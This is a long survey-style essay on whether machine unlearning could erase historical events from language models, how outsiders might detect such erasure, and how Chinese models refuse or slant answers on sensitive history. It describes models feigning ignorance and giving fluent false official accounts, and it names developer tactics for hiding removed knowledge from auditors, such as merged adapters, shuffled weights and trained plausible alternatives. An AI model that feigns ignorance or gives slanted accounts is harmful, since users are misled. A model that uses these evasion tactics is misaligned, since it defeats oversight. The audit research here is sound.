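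Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether the loss is reversible and whether it spreads to the retain set. A developer wants an irreversible loss confined to the forget set. They never saw this in their main experiments, where training on a tenth of the forget set restored performance. They found a possible case with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised it only to 31.5%. But the relearning text in this experiment was unrelated to the forget set, which makes recovery much harder. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, so the loss was not clearly confined to the forget set.

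If a researcher runs a relearning test by training a model on the forget set and the knowledge returns, the training may have either recovered it or taught it again. Recovery from unrelated text, as with Circuit Breaking, is better evidence that the knowledge was still there. Researchers can also withhold part of the forget set. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten famous people using 801 passages and gives the relearning attacker a random half of them. If facts that appear only in the other half also came back, the model must have kept them.

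This weakness is more serious for historical events. Making a virus more dangerous takes a large body of connected knowledge, and a model that never had it needs a lot of training to learn it. The core facts of an event such as the Sverdlovsk leak are a date, a place, a cause and a death toll. One short article could probably teach these to any model, whether it had unlearned them or never known them, so training on the facts themselves would barely distinguish the two cases. A useful test would train the model on other events, or on half of what is known about this one, and check whether the facts left out of the training returned.

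### Asking many times

Most tests of unlearning check one answer per question, which the model builds by choosing the most probable token at each step. Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If an unlearned model reveals a fact in 2% of its answers, a single answer will probably not reveal it, but the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%.

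Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a measure called leak@k. They ask a question $k$ times, score each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully it gives away the forgotten fact, and take the expected value of the highest score:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

They applied it to TOFU, a benchmark of 200 authors invented by an AI model. Because the authors do not exist, researchers can train one model on all of them and another on all except the forget set. Here are some of the scores, with tokens sampled at full randomness:

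| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a stronger variant | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the team's own method | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current unlearning gives only an illusion of forgetting. That seems right for NPO, which leaks more than the retrained model at every point. RMU's score on the WMDP biology questions also rose with repeated sampling. But the retrained model still reached 0.622 despite never having seen the forgotten authors, so most of that score must come from lucky guessing or lenient marking. In a similar test on news articles, a model that had never trained on the relevant article gave the correct new number of a Polish bus route, 669, in one of its 64 attempts.

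A leak@k score therefore means little without a retrained model or some other estimate of the guessing rate. This matters for history because a model can guess the decade of a massacre much more easily than the names of the dead. The comparison also casts doubt on RULE's low score. Under the standard definition of unlearning, that score should match the retrained model's. RULE's model instead avoids the right answer far more consistently than the retrained model does, which might reveal that someone made it unlearn the subject.

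### People, novels and news

According to *OBLIVIATE* (2025), researchers have three reasons to make language models unlearn: copyright, privacy and harmful outputs. The standard tests are the Harry Potter novels for copyright, TOFU's invented authors for privacy and WMDP for harmful outputs. None of these concerns the historical record, but some of the experiments come close.

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models forget 200 of the world's most famous people, one by one or in batches. They had the model generate text about each person, then used that text for unlearning in place of a supplied forget set. This method would suit a censor because it requires only a name and a copy of the model. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets, more than half of them phrased to trick the model into revealing what it was meant to forget. Another 11,379 questions cover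 neighbouring knowledge, such as people and works linked from the target's Wikipedia page.

Gradient ascent and NPO were among the more successful methods. But models that failed plain questions still produced the facts when the team asked them to fill in a blank or used one of the trick prompts. Unlearning a person also damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects, and unlearning many people at once could make the model collapse. Jin and colleagues argue that a person is a clearer target than a skill, because it is easier to say which facts are about Stephen King than which facts belong to hazardous biology. That should also apply to a named event, although the people, places and institutions involved have histories of their own.

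In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) altered a model so that it described the character Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing him is harder than the original study had reported. According to *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), the altered model readily gave the facts about him when asked in Russian. Accounts of a widely reported event exist in many languages, so unlearning that works in one language could fail in another.

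*The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists false replies from the altered model stating that J.K. Rowling did not write the books and that no series called "Harry Potter" exists. Such answers are merely odd when they concern a novel, but the same kind of answer about a massacre would amount to denying that it happened, even if the engineers had only wanted to remove the model's knowledge of it.

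Researchers sometimes count pretended ignorance as successful unlearning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used prompts and filters, which don't change the weights, to make a model act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. One reply listed under "correct unlearning" described the model as blinking innocently and denied that it knew of any magical device for time travel. Judged only by its answers, such a model appears to have forgotten as well as any other, even though it still has all the knowledge.

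The news section of *MUSE* (2024), the benchmark that includes the bus route, is the closest thing to a test on events, but it is still not very close. The instructions for writing its questions require details from a single article that nobody could supply from common knowledge. That makes sense for copyright, where the aim is to remove one publisher's text, but a censor wants to remove something that many people know and many publishers have reported.

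A literature search in December 2026 found no published experiment that removed a documented atrocity, or any other major historical event, from a language model, though unpublished work may exist. For now, claims about how well unlearning would erase an event are based on these related cases.

### Whether events are harder to remove than skills

The most useful evidence is on how often a fact is repeated in training. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group appearing ten times as often as the others. They then had the models unlearn answers to questions such as where a person worked. Accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for frequent and rare biographies alike. But when the models were given the start of a biography to continue, they recovered frequent facts about 20 percentage points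 more often than rare ones. Larger models could still complete more of the facts after they had stopped answering the questions.

They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data are public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in those data, and compared common pairs with pairs at least 100 times rarer. The common pairs were harder to remove for capitals, book authors and assorted facts from Wikipedia. In some cases the model stopped answering direct questions correctly, but when they showed it a question with the answer and asked whether the answer was true, its score stayed above 99% of its original level.

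By this reasoning, a famous event retold in thousands of articles should be harder to remove than a specialised laboratory method described in a few dozen papers, and an event with only a handful of accounts should be easier. Events that a government has already kept out of the press have few accounts, so they should be the easiest for a censor to remove.

Krishnan and colleagues did not study events or skills, however, and frequency is only part of the comparison. An event may be harder to remove than a skill but also harder to restore, because general science may let a model rebuild a skill but not an event. To test this, researchers would need two forget sets, one of events and one of skills, that appear equally often in the training data and contain a similar number of facts. They could then apply the same method at the same strength to each set and compare how much knowledge the model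 loses and later recovers. They could already count how often each set appears in the training data of an open model such as OLMo.

### What the usual scores would miss

If a developer used RMU or NPO to make a model unlearn a historical event, accuracy on questions about the event would fall, and relearning and leak@k would indicate how much knowledge remained. The results could well differ from those for hazardous biology, because the event might be more widely reported, involve fewer facts or be easier to guess. But results for a famous virus and an obscure one would differ in the same way, so none of these measurements would show why the developer removed the knowledge.

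The scores developers usually publish would reveal even less, because they cover only subjects chosen in advance. Several of MMLU's 57 subjects are on history, but forgetting one event would change the average little, if at all. RWKU's questions about neighbouring knowledge are a better example to follow. Someone could write a similar set on past accidents, epidemics and weapons programmes, and developers could report scores on it whenever they make a model unlearn biology.

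Losing history can even improve a model's result on WMDP itself. The benchmark's questions on past biological attacks cover the methods, strains and delivery systems that attackers chose, because Li and colleagues reasoned that such information could help someone plan another attack. A model that forgot what happened in those attacks, along with how the attackers carried them out, would get more of the questions wrong and so be rated safer.

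## Forensic experiments: detecting a change and identifying its subject

The researchers in those experiments had done the unlearning themselves, so they knew what to test for. An outsider with a finished model doesn't know whether it has been made to unlearn anything, or what the subject was. Evidence of unlearning can be clear without indicating the subject, and most methods for identifying the subject start from the assumption that the model has unlearned one.

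How much an outsider can find out depends on their access to the model. Anyone can question a public chatbot. With an openly released model, an examiner can also inspect the weights, and sometimes the base model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that questions alone give the lowest level of assurance, and compares an audit of a model's internals to a software audit with access to the source code. The experiments mostly support this, although questions can be enough when a model refuses to discuss what it has unlearned.

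### Detecting a change

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, looked for traces of unlearning in answers unrelated to the forgotten subject. They used RMU and NPO to make models unlearn the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, then asked the original and unlearned versions the same questions. A small classifier learned to tell which version had produced an answer, using either the text or the activations from which the model computes next-word probabilities.

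They report accuracy of over 90% on unrelated questions, but the figure depends heavily on the method and the access. According to PaperNotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an online summary of the study, NPO was easy to detect from text alone, with 99–100% accuracy on Zephyr-7B. RMU was harder. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists these scores for MMLU questions, where guessing would get about 50%:

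| Model | Accuracy at detecting RMU from text |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% |

Accuracy with access to the activations was generally above 90% for all four models. PaperNotes cites a question about algorithms for spatial clustering. Both versions of Yi-34B answered it correctly and gave sensible explanations, but their activations differed. Even on unrelated text, RMU shifts the activations slightly in a consistent direction. Chen and colleagues found such a shift in the thirteenth layer of Yi-34B.

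To train the classifier, an examiner needs some models known to be original and others known to be unlearned. When the team trained it only on answers to WMDP questions, its accuracy on Llama's answers to MMLU questions fell from 79% to 52%. An examiner who has only the suspect model must train the classifier on other models and hope that the trace looks similar. Wizwand lists accuracies from 75% to 99.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on which model supplied the training examples.

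An accuracy score also combines missed cases with false alarms. If a classifier is 79% accurate and errs at the same rate on answers from the original and unlearned versions, it wrongly flags about a fifth of the original's answers. Pooling hundreds of answers would help only if the examiner knew how often the classifier flags answers from an untouched model of the same kind. The classifier learned to separate originals from unlearned versions, so it might also flag a model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, such as writing better poetry.

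All the unlearned models had lost the same hazardous knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether the trace would look different if the lost subject were a massacre. A follow-up test came closer to identifying the subject, though the examiner still has to think of the right question. PaperNotes reports that once the team knew a model had unlearned something, they could use statistics on its output probabilities to tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a question belonged to the forget set.

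### Finding the subject by asking questions

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, automated the search for the right question. They assume that a model has unlearned something and that it now refuses, or pleads ignorance, when a user asks about it. Their method sees only the model's text and needs no base model. It works as follows:

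1. Collect questions that are known to be outside the forget set. Extract the names from them and turn the rest into templates, such as "Where was ___ born?"
2. Put names into templates, ask the model, and score how closely each answer resembles a refusal.
3. For each name, keep a running total $\alpha$ for refusals and another, $\beta$, for ordinary answers. The current estimate that this name is the target is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Templates that produce refusals whatever the name lose influence.
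4. Choose the next question partly at random, favouring the names and templates that look most promising so far.
5. Ask an equal number of further questions about the leading names. Then put the winner into every template and keep the questions that the model refuses most strongly.

The team tested the search on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, with three unlearning methods, including NPO, and three synthetic datasets. In TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, 223 names and 3,606 templates make 804,138 possible questions. Using 5,000 of them, the search identified the forgotten author in every run, while the same number of random questions succeeded in 18.5% of runs. When the team let the search stop as soon as one name was clearly ahead, it needed an average of 2,488 questions.

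It was also right every time on the other two datasets, and it reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions. The search could identify the subject even when the answers were suppressed. On PISTOL, a dataset about relationships between pairs of entities, models treated with NPO scored zero for revealing the forgotten answers, but the search still recovered 96% of the questions they had unlearned.

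Only 58% to 68% of the questions on the reconstructed lists matched the forget set, because unlearning one fact can make a model refuse questions about related facts. On PISTOL, this led even an exhaustive search of every possible question to rank the wrong pair first in 11% of runs. When a model had unlearned two people, the method always ranked both above everyone else but did not reliably detect that there were two. For one pair of authors in TOFU, it found the correct number in four of nine runs.

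The largest gap in the ranking determines how many names the method reports. The method would therefore report at least one name for a model that had unlearned nothing, so it can't also test whether unlearning took place.

A historian could adapt the procedure by using names of events from an encyclopedia and templates such as "How many people died in ___?" The erased event would have to be on the list, so the search could detect the removal of a famous massacre but not of an accident that a government has hidden successfully. The model would also have to refuse to answer. If a developer had trained it to give a false official account, the search would miss the event because the answers would be fluent.

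Even a strong result would not show what the developer had done, because ordinary refusal training could produce the same pattern of answers as unlearning. Au and colleagues expect the same approach to work on any training that makes a model avoid chosen subjects.

### Finding the subject from the weights

Some unlearned models give a plausible wrong answer instead of refusing. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) studies these models. A membership inference attack normally tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. This paper's attacks try to tell whether a question was in the model's forget set, and it reports up to 99% accuracy across tests on 258 unlearned models.

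A preprint of the same work, Mou, Deepak and colleagues, in *FUMA*, explains how. They made each copy of Llama-2 7B unlearn one question and its answer, either about TOFU's invented authors or about the real public figures in RWKU. The examiner received five questions, exactly one of which the model had unlearned, and had to choose it without seeing the original answers. The results for 101 models were:

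| Evidence used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reading the model's answers | 22.5% |
| Best measure of the model's prediction error | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient inside the adapter compared with outside it | 99.0% |

The gradient for a question is the list of adjustments that a training step on it would make to the model's weights. Mou and colleagues think unlearning leaves a sharp local bump in the model's error, so small changes to the weights have an unusually large effect on the forgotten question. High error alone is a poor sign of unlearning because some questions are hard for any model.

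GPT-4 did barely better than guessing here, while Au and colleagues could identify the subject from answers alone. The results probably differ because the unlearned models behaved differently. A refusal is easier to notice among normal answers than a plausible wrong answer, at least for a reader who isn't told the correct answer.

The 99% figure depends on the team's use of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that contains the whole change while the original weights stay the same. The team used it to save storage. An examiner who can see the adapter separately already knows where the change is and can recover the earlier model by removing the adapter. A developer can prevent this by merging the adapter into the other weights before releasing the model. When the team used only the gradients outside the adapter, the right question ranked first 32.7% of the time. They suggest that their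 attacks would also work on models whose weights had all changed, but leave testing this to future work.

The method did work with long lists. With 1,000 candidate questions instead of five, the comparison inside and outside the adapter was still right 98% of the time. In another test, the examiner knew only the rough scope of RWKU's topics, which left 2,878 possible questions. The method picked the three most likely topics, then searched their questions. It found the right one for 90% of 30 models.

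Like the search by questioning, this method ranks the candidates, so one always comes first. The experiments don't test the method when none of the candidates is in the forget set, so they give no false-alarm rate for that case.

More thorough unlearning made the subject easier to identify. When the forget set grew from one question to twenty on the same topic, the correct subject's lead over the runner-up grew about twentyfold. Erasing an event means removing many connected facts, so it should leave a stronger trace than removing a single fact.

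Mou and colleagues suggest that developers could hide what they have removed by training the model on plausible alternatives instead of trying to delete the fact. They compare this to memories that fade among "competing narratives". This might be a good way to protect someone's medical history, but using it on a massacre would be narrative steering, in which a model gives a slanted or false official account instead of refusing to answer.

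### Comparing a model with its base version

An examiner who has the weights of both the finished model and its base model can subtract one set from the other. Nearly every chatbot will show a difference, because developers fine-tune base models to hold conversations. The examiner then has to work out what the difference does, which is harder than detecting it.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this with singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into simpler parts. Each layer of a language model contains several such tables, or matrices, which turn one list of activations into another. If $W_{base}$ and $W_{post}$ are the same matrix before and after fine-tuning, the decomposition is

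$$W_{post} - W_{base} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each term acts as a rule. The more the incoming activations point in the direction $v_i$, the more the term pushes the output along $u_i$, with the push scaled by $\sigma_i$. The decomposition sorts the rules by strength, so an examiner can look at the few that account for most of the change. After unlearning, one of them might amount to "when the text is about Harry Potter, push the output towards something else".

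Their program, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest rules from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the finished model and records how closely the activations align with each output direction $u_i$. Any later text that falls outside the recorded range on any direction raises a flag. They tried it on three published models:

| Model | Questions on unlearned content flagged | False alarms |
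|---|---|---|
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The false-alarm rate can be limited in advance. If normal conversations all come from the same source, each new one has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new maximum after $n-1$ others, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

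$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

In a 32-layer model, WeightWatch ignores the last three layers and monitors 1,160 directions in the others. After 27,000 conversations, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 8.6%. The observed rates were much lower, partly because a text that is unusual in one direction is often unusual in others.

The low score for RMU means that WeightWatch missed almost two-thirds of the questions on hazardous subjects. When Zhong and Raghunathan cancelled the activations along the directions it did find, the model regained 77% of its original performance on WMDP biology and 39% on cybersecurity. Because they hadn't taught it any biology, the recovery supports the view of Ren and colleagues that RMU suppresses knowledge.

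For these tests, the researchers had removed conversations about the unlearned subject from the normal set, which an outsider could do only if they already knew the subject. In a more realistic search, they ran a mixed collection of conversations through the models and read those with the most extreme alignments. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. But the method can find only subjects that appear in the collection, and general chat logs may contain nothing on an obscure industrial accident. An examiner would have to add questions about a long list of events.

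Zhong and Raghunathan then examined three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations for each. For every direction, GPT-5.1 wrote a short label from the ten conversations with the highest alignment and the ten with the lowest. Six of Qwen's labels, about 0.5%, contained a word beginning with "politi", and none of OLMo's or Llama's did. One of the six described "Mostly Chinese political essays". Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that Qwen's fine-tuning probably included Chinese political material, and note that the model's answers on topics such as Taiwan follow the Chinese government's position.

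A political label on a direction is evidence of political content in the fine-tuning, not of historical erasure. A company could add essays praising a government without removing anything, although the essays might teach the model to avoid discussing certain events. The lack of a political label doesn't prove much either. None of OLMo's directions had one, yet about 2–4% of the examples sampled from its public fine-tuning data were political.

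All of this depends on a trustworthy base model. If a developer filtered the training data or made the model unlearn an event before publishing the base version, both sets of weights have the same gap and subtracting them can't reveal it. A developer could also shuffle the finished model's weights so that they no longer line up with the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this would look suspicious, because the difference would be far too large for ordinary fine-tuning.

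### When the model never learned about the event

Data filtering leaves no unlearning trace, because there was nothing to unlearn. The only earlier version of the model is the random weights training started from. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the effect of filtering out hazardous biology because they had also trained a model without the filter, but outsiders rarely have such a model for comparison.

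The difficulty shows up in experiments on telling forgotten facts from facts a model never saw. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli (2026) describe their entry to a shared task in which programs had to decide whether a model had kept, forgotten, or never encountered each fact about invented people. Their program used statistics on how confident the model was in each word of its answer, which requires more access than most chatbots allow.

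The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score between 0 and 1 over the three categories. Their best result was 0.33, from a three-billion-parameter model when they combined several questions about the same person. The same model scored 0.28 on single facts. A program that put every fact in the same category could score as much as 0.33. The entry beat the organisers' baseline and was more even across the categories, but it was far from reliable. The models were small, and better methods may exist.

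Another approach is to use the training data to predict what a model should know. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 25% with ten relevant documents to over 55% with 10,000. When they retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, it did worse on the corresponding questions, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

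An examiner could use such a curve as an expected-knowledge test: count the documents about an event, predict the model's accuracy on questions about it, and look for events where it does far worse. The curve shows why a single missing answer means little. If a model answers 45% of questions at a given level of coverage, it misses any one of them more than half the time. If it misses all of 20 questions about the same event, and each miss is independent, the probability is

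$$0.55^{20} \approx 0.0000064$$

or about six in a million. But the misses aren't independent. A model that has failed to learn that an accident happened will also fail on its date, its cause and the number of dead. The examiner should therefore put the same kinds of question to several hundred other events with similar coverage, and see how often the model draws a complete blank on those.

The result also depends on which documents the examiner counts. If the developer filtered out every account of an event, the training data will contain no documents about it, so the examiner will predict that the model knows nothing about the event and its ignorance will look normal. To detect filtering, the examiner has to count documents in an outside collection, such as a large web archive, and compare that count with the training data or the model's answers. A gap between the archive and the training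 data suggests filtering. If the documents are in the training data but the model can't use them, later unlearning or refusal training is more likely. Krishnan and colleagues' counts for OLMo show that comparing the training data with the model's answers is practical for an open model.

The training data of most commercial models are secret, so the examiner has only the archive and the model's answers. A gap in those answers may have an innocent explanation. The model may have learned mainly from texts in another language or from texts written before the event became known, or a filter for badly formatted pages may have removed a survivors' website along with thousands of others. The archive is also unreliable for events that a government has kept out of its own press, so the examiner would need to count foreign and émigré sources too.

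If investigators don't have an otherwise identical model without the suspected change, they can use other models as a partial substitute. If ten models trained on similar web data can describe an accident and one can't, the difference needs explaining. But developers in the same country may all work under the same restrictions, so the comparison should include models from other countries.

### False alarms when scanning thousands of events

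An examiner doesn't know in advance which events a developer might have erased, so they may want to scan a long list. Because most events on the list will be untouched, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Suppose the list has 10,000 events and the developer has erased ten. If a test flags a share $s$ of erased events and a share $f$ of untouched ones, and $p$ is the share of events on the list that the developer erased, the proportion of flags that are correct is

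$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p = 0.001$. WeightWatch's rates are for single questions, and its authors didn't test it on historical events, but they give an idea of what a fairly good test might do:

| Rates borrowed from | Erased events flagged, out of 10 | Untouched events flagged, out of 9,990 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | 9.1 | 179 | 4.8% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 3.6 | 74 | 4.7% |
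| Circuit Breaker | 9.5 | 90 | 9.6% |

Even with the best of these rates, nine flags in ten would be wrong. An expected-knowledge test with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would flag about 500 untouched events, so even if it caught all ten erased ones, 98% of its flags would be wrong.

For 90% of flags to be correct while still catching 95% of erased events, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,400. An examiner could lower it by asking more questions about each event. Suppose the examiner asks two questions and flags an event only if both raise an alarm. With the Circuit Breaker rates and independent errors, this would catch 9.1 of the ten erased events and wrongly flag 0.8 of the others, so 92% of flags would be correct. Real errors would overlap, since an event with an unusual name or technical vocabulary might raise both alarms even if it had not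 been erased. The true share of correct flags would therefore lie somewhere between 10% and 92%. An examiner could narrow that range by running the same questions on events that nobody has a motive to hide, but confirming a rate as low as one in 9,400 would take tens of thousands of such events.

A short list makes the test's flags more reliable. Suppose historians name 20 events that a particular government has tried to conceal, and the developer has erased ten of them. With the same Circuit Breaker rates and one question per event, the test would flag on average 9.5 of the erased events and 0.09 of the others, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. The improvement comes from the historians' evidence rather than from a better test, and the examiner must have that evidence before looking at the model. A list made only of events that one government wants hidden would miss history that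 a biosecurity filter removed by accident.

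## What models in use say about politically sensitive history

Most people who suspect a gap in a model can only ask it questions, because they have neither its weights nor a base model to compare it with. Researchers have done this on a large scale, mostly with Chinese models, because China's government has published rules on what such models may produce. Most of these studies mix questions about past events, such as the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, with questions about living dissidents and the status of Taiwan, and with requests for help with a protest.

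### The same questions for Chinese and other models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from elsewhere. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

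When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models, all versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had a rate of 8%, so which model was worse depends on whether refusals or errors are counted.

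Individual errors are hard to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as "a Japanese scientist". That might be censorship, but a model trained on very little text about Liu could have made up the same biography. Another reply is harder to explain by a lack of training data. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model answered that no official information in China identified him as one.

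The survey probably undercounts evasion. Its program recorded a refusal only when an answer contained certain stock phrases and was under 100 characters long, so it would have missed long, polite refusals. Pan and Xu also queried the models through the interfaces that companies provide for programmers. When they tried the services by hand, they found censorship of whole conversations and of accounts, which their figures leave out. Most of the models date from 2023.

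### Stock answers and slanted ones

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer properly but other models would. They used 1,965 articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet to draw up a list of 96 sensitive topics. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, and dropped any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. They kept the remaining questions that R1 censored, which numbered about 10,030 and were all in English.

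R1 normally writes out some reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it went straight to a stock reply. In 2.7% of cases the reply was a refusal, as when the team asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. In the other 97.3% it was a standard passage favourable to China. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 wrote that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and gave no history of the movement. Counting only refusals would have found about 270 censored answers and missed more than 9,700.

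Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that R1 censored, so their figures show what form the censorship takes but not how often it happens. The missing reasoning suggests that the developer trained R1 to respond in a particular way to these topics, because a model that lacked the facts would be more likely to reason its way to a wrong answer.

R1 gave the same kinds of reply when people ran it on their own computers, where DeepSeek could not filter its output. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the behaviour also persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found a way of asking that bypassed this behaviour for about 98% of their sample. This suggests that the training had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) investigates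 this with questions on 12 topics, including the Great Leap Forward.

Models may be starting to give the official account of sensitive history instead of refusing outright to discuss it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports this shift in Chinese models that work with both images and text. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but a fluent official account gives no sign that anything is missing.

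Press reports don't always distinguish these cases. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The report's summary adds that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". That would be literally true only if Alibaba had removed the event from Qwen or never trained Qwen on it. We can't infer either from an evasive answer, since R1 also evaded questions that it could answer when someone asked in a different way.

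### What the Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause also forbids promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography.

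The article doesn't name any historical event. A company must judge for itself whether an account of the 1989 killings might harm the nation's image, and it has good reason to be cautious. According to Pan and Xu, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also audits companies afterwards and can impose penalties under several other laws.

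In a 2025 campaign, the regulator grouped these dangers together, reporting that companies had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". It also reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, so the regulator's demands cover what a model learns as well as what it answers.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued more detailed tests in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, developers are to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". The document's annex lists 31 risks, and the first group includes subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image alongside terrorism, violence and pornography.

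Under the same document, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample must include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history, and heroes and martyrs. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese history. It has to answer many of them without breaking Article 4, so the rules favor an approved account over a refusal.

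These rules make it harder to tell safety filtering from censorship by reading a developer's paperwork. A company could filter out bomb-making instructions and testimony about a massacre in the same pass and truthfully report both as compliance with a security standard. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. But when a company trains the restrictions into a model's weights, as DeepSeek appears to have done with R1, people who download the model in other countries get them too.

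### Filters around the model

Chinese companies use more than training to control what their chat services say. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi for separate programs that block content before or after the model runs. They presented the study, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, at a security conference in February 2026.

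The team worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They planned to run every version five times on every service, for a total of 6,000 tests. A program typed the questions into the website as a person would, while the researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server.

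They found blocking when the question arrived, while the service was searching the web, and when the answer came out. In four of the services, a question blocked on arrival failed every time. Blocking of answers was much less consistent. Sometimes a service produced part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. The intercepted traffic contained search results and nearly complete answers that the user's browser never displayed.

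Deleting an answer that the service has just written is unusually direct evidence of deliberate blocking, because a gap in the training data could not cause the deletion. It is weaker evidence about what the model itself knows, because the team had left web search on and the facts in a deleted answer may have come from a page the service had just found. A question blocked on arrival reveals even less about the model's knowledge, because the model may never have received it.

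### Changing only the country

A model that refuses a political request may simply be cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, first tried to rule this out by comparing refusals of harmful political requests with refusals of equally harmful non-political ones. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for the political requests. But when the team shuffled the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. The 18-point difference also disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

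Their second experiment was much more informative because it used matched pairs, questions alike in form and severity that differ only in the event or country they concern. The team wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each came in a version about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place, and only the names changed. The models refused the following shares in English:

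| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition when the request concerned a Canadian city, but declined and directed the user to official channels when it concerned Chinese cities. Neither general caution nor an inability to plan petitions can explain this difference.

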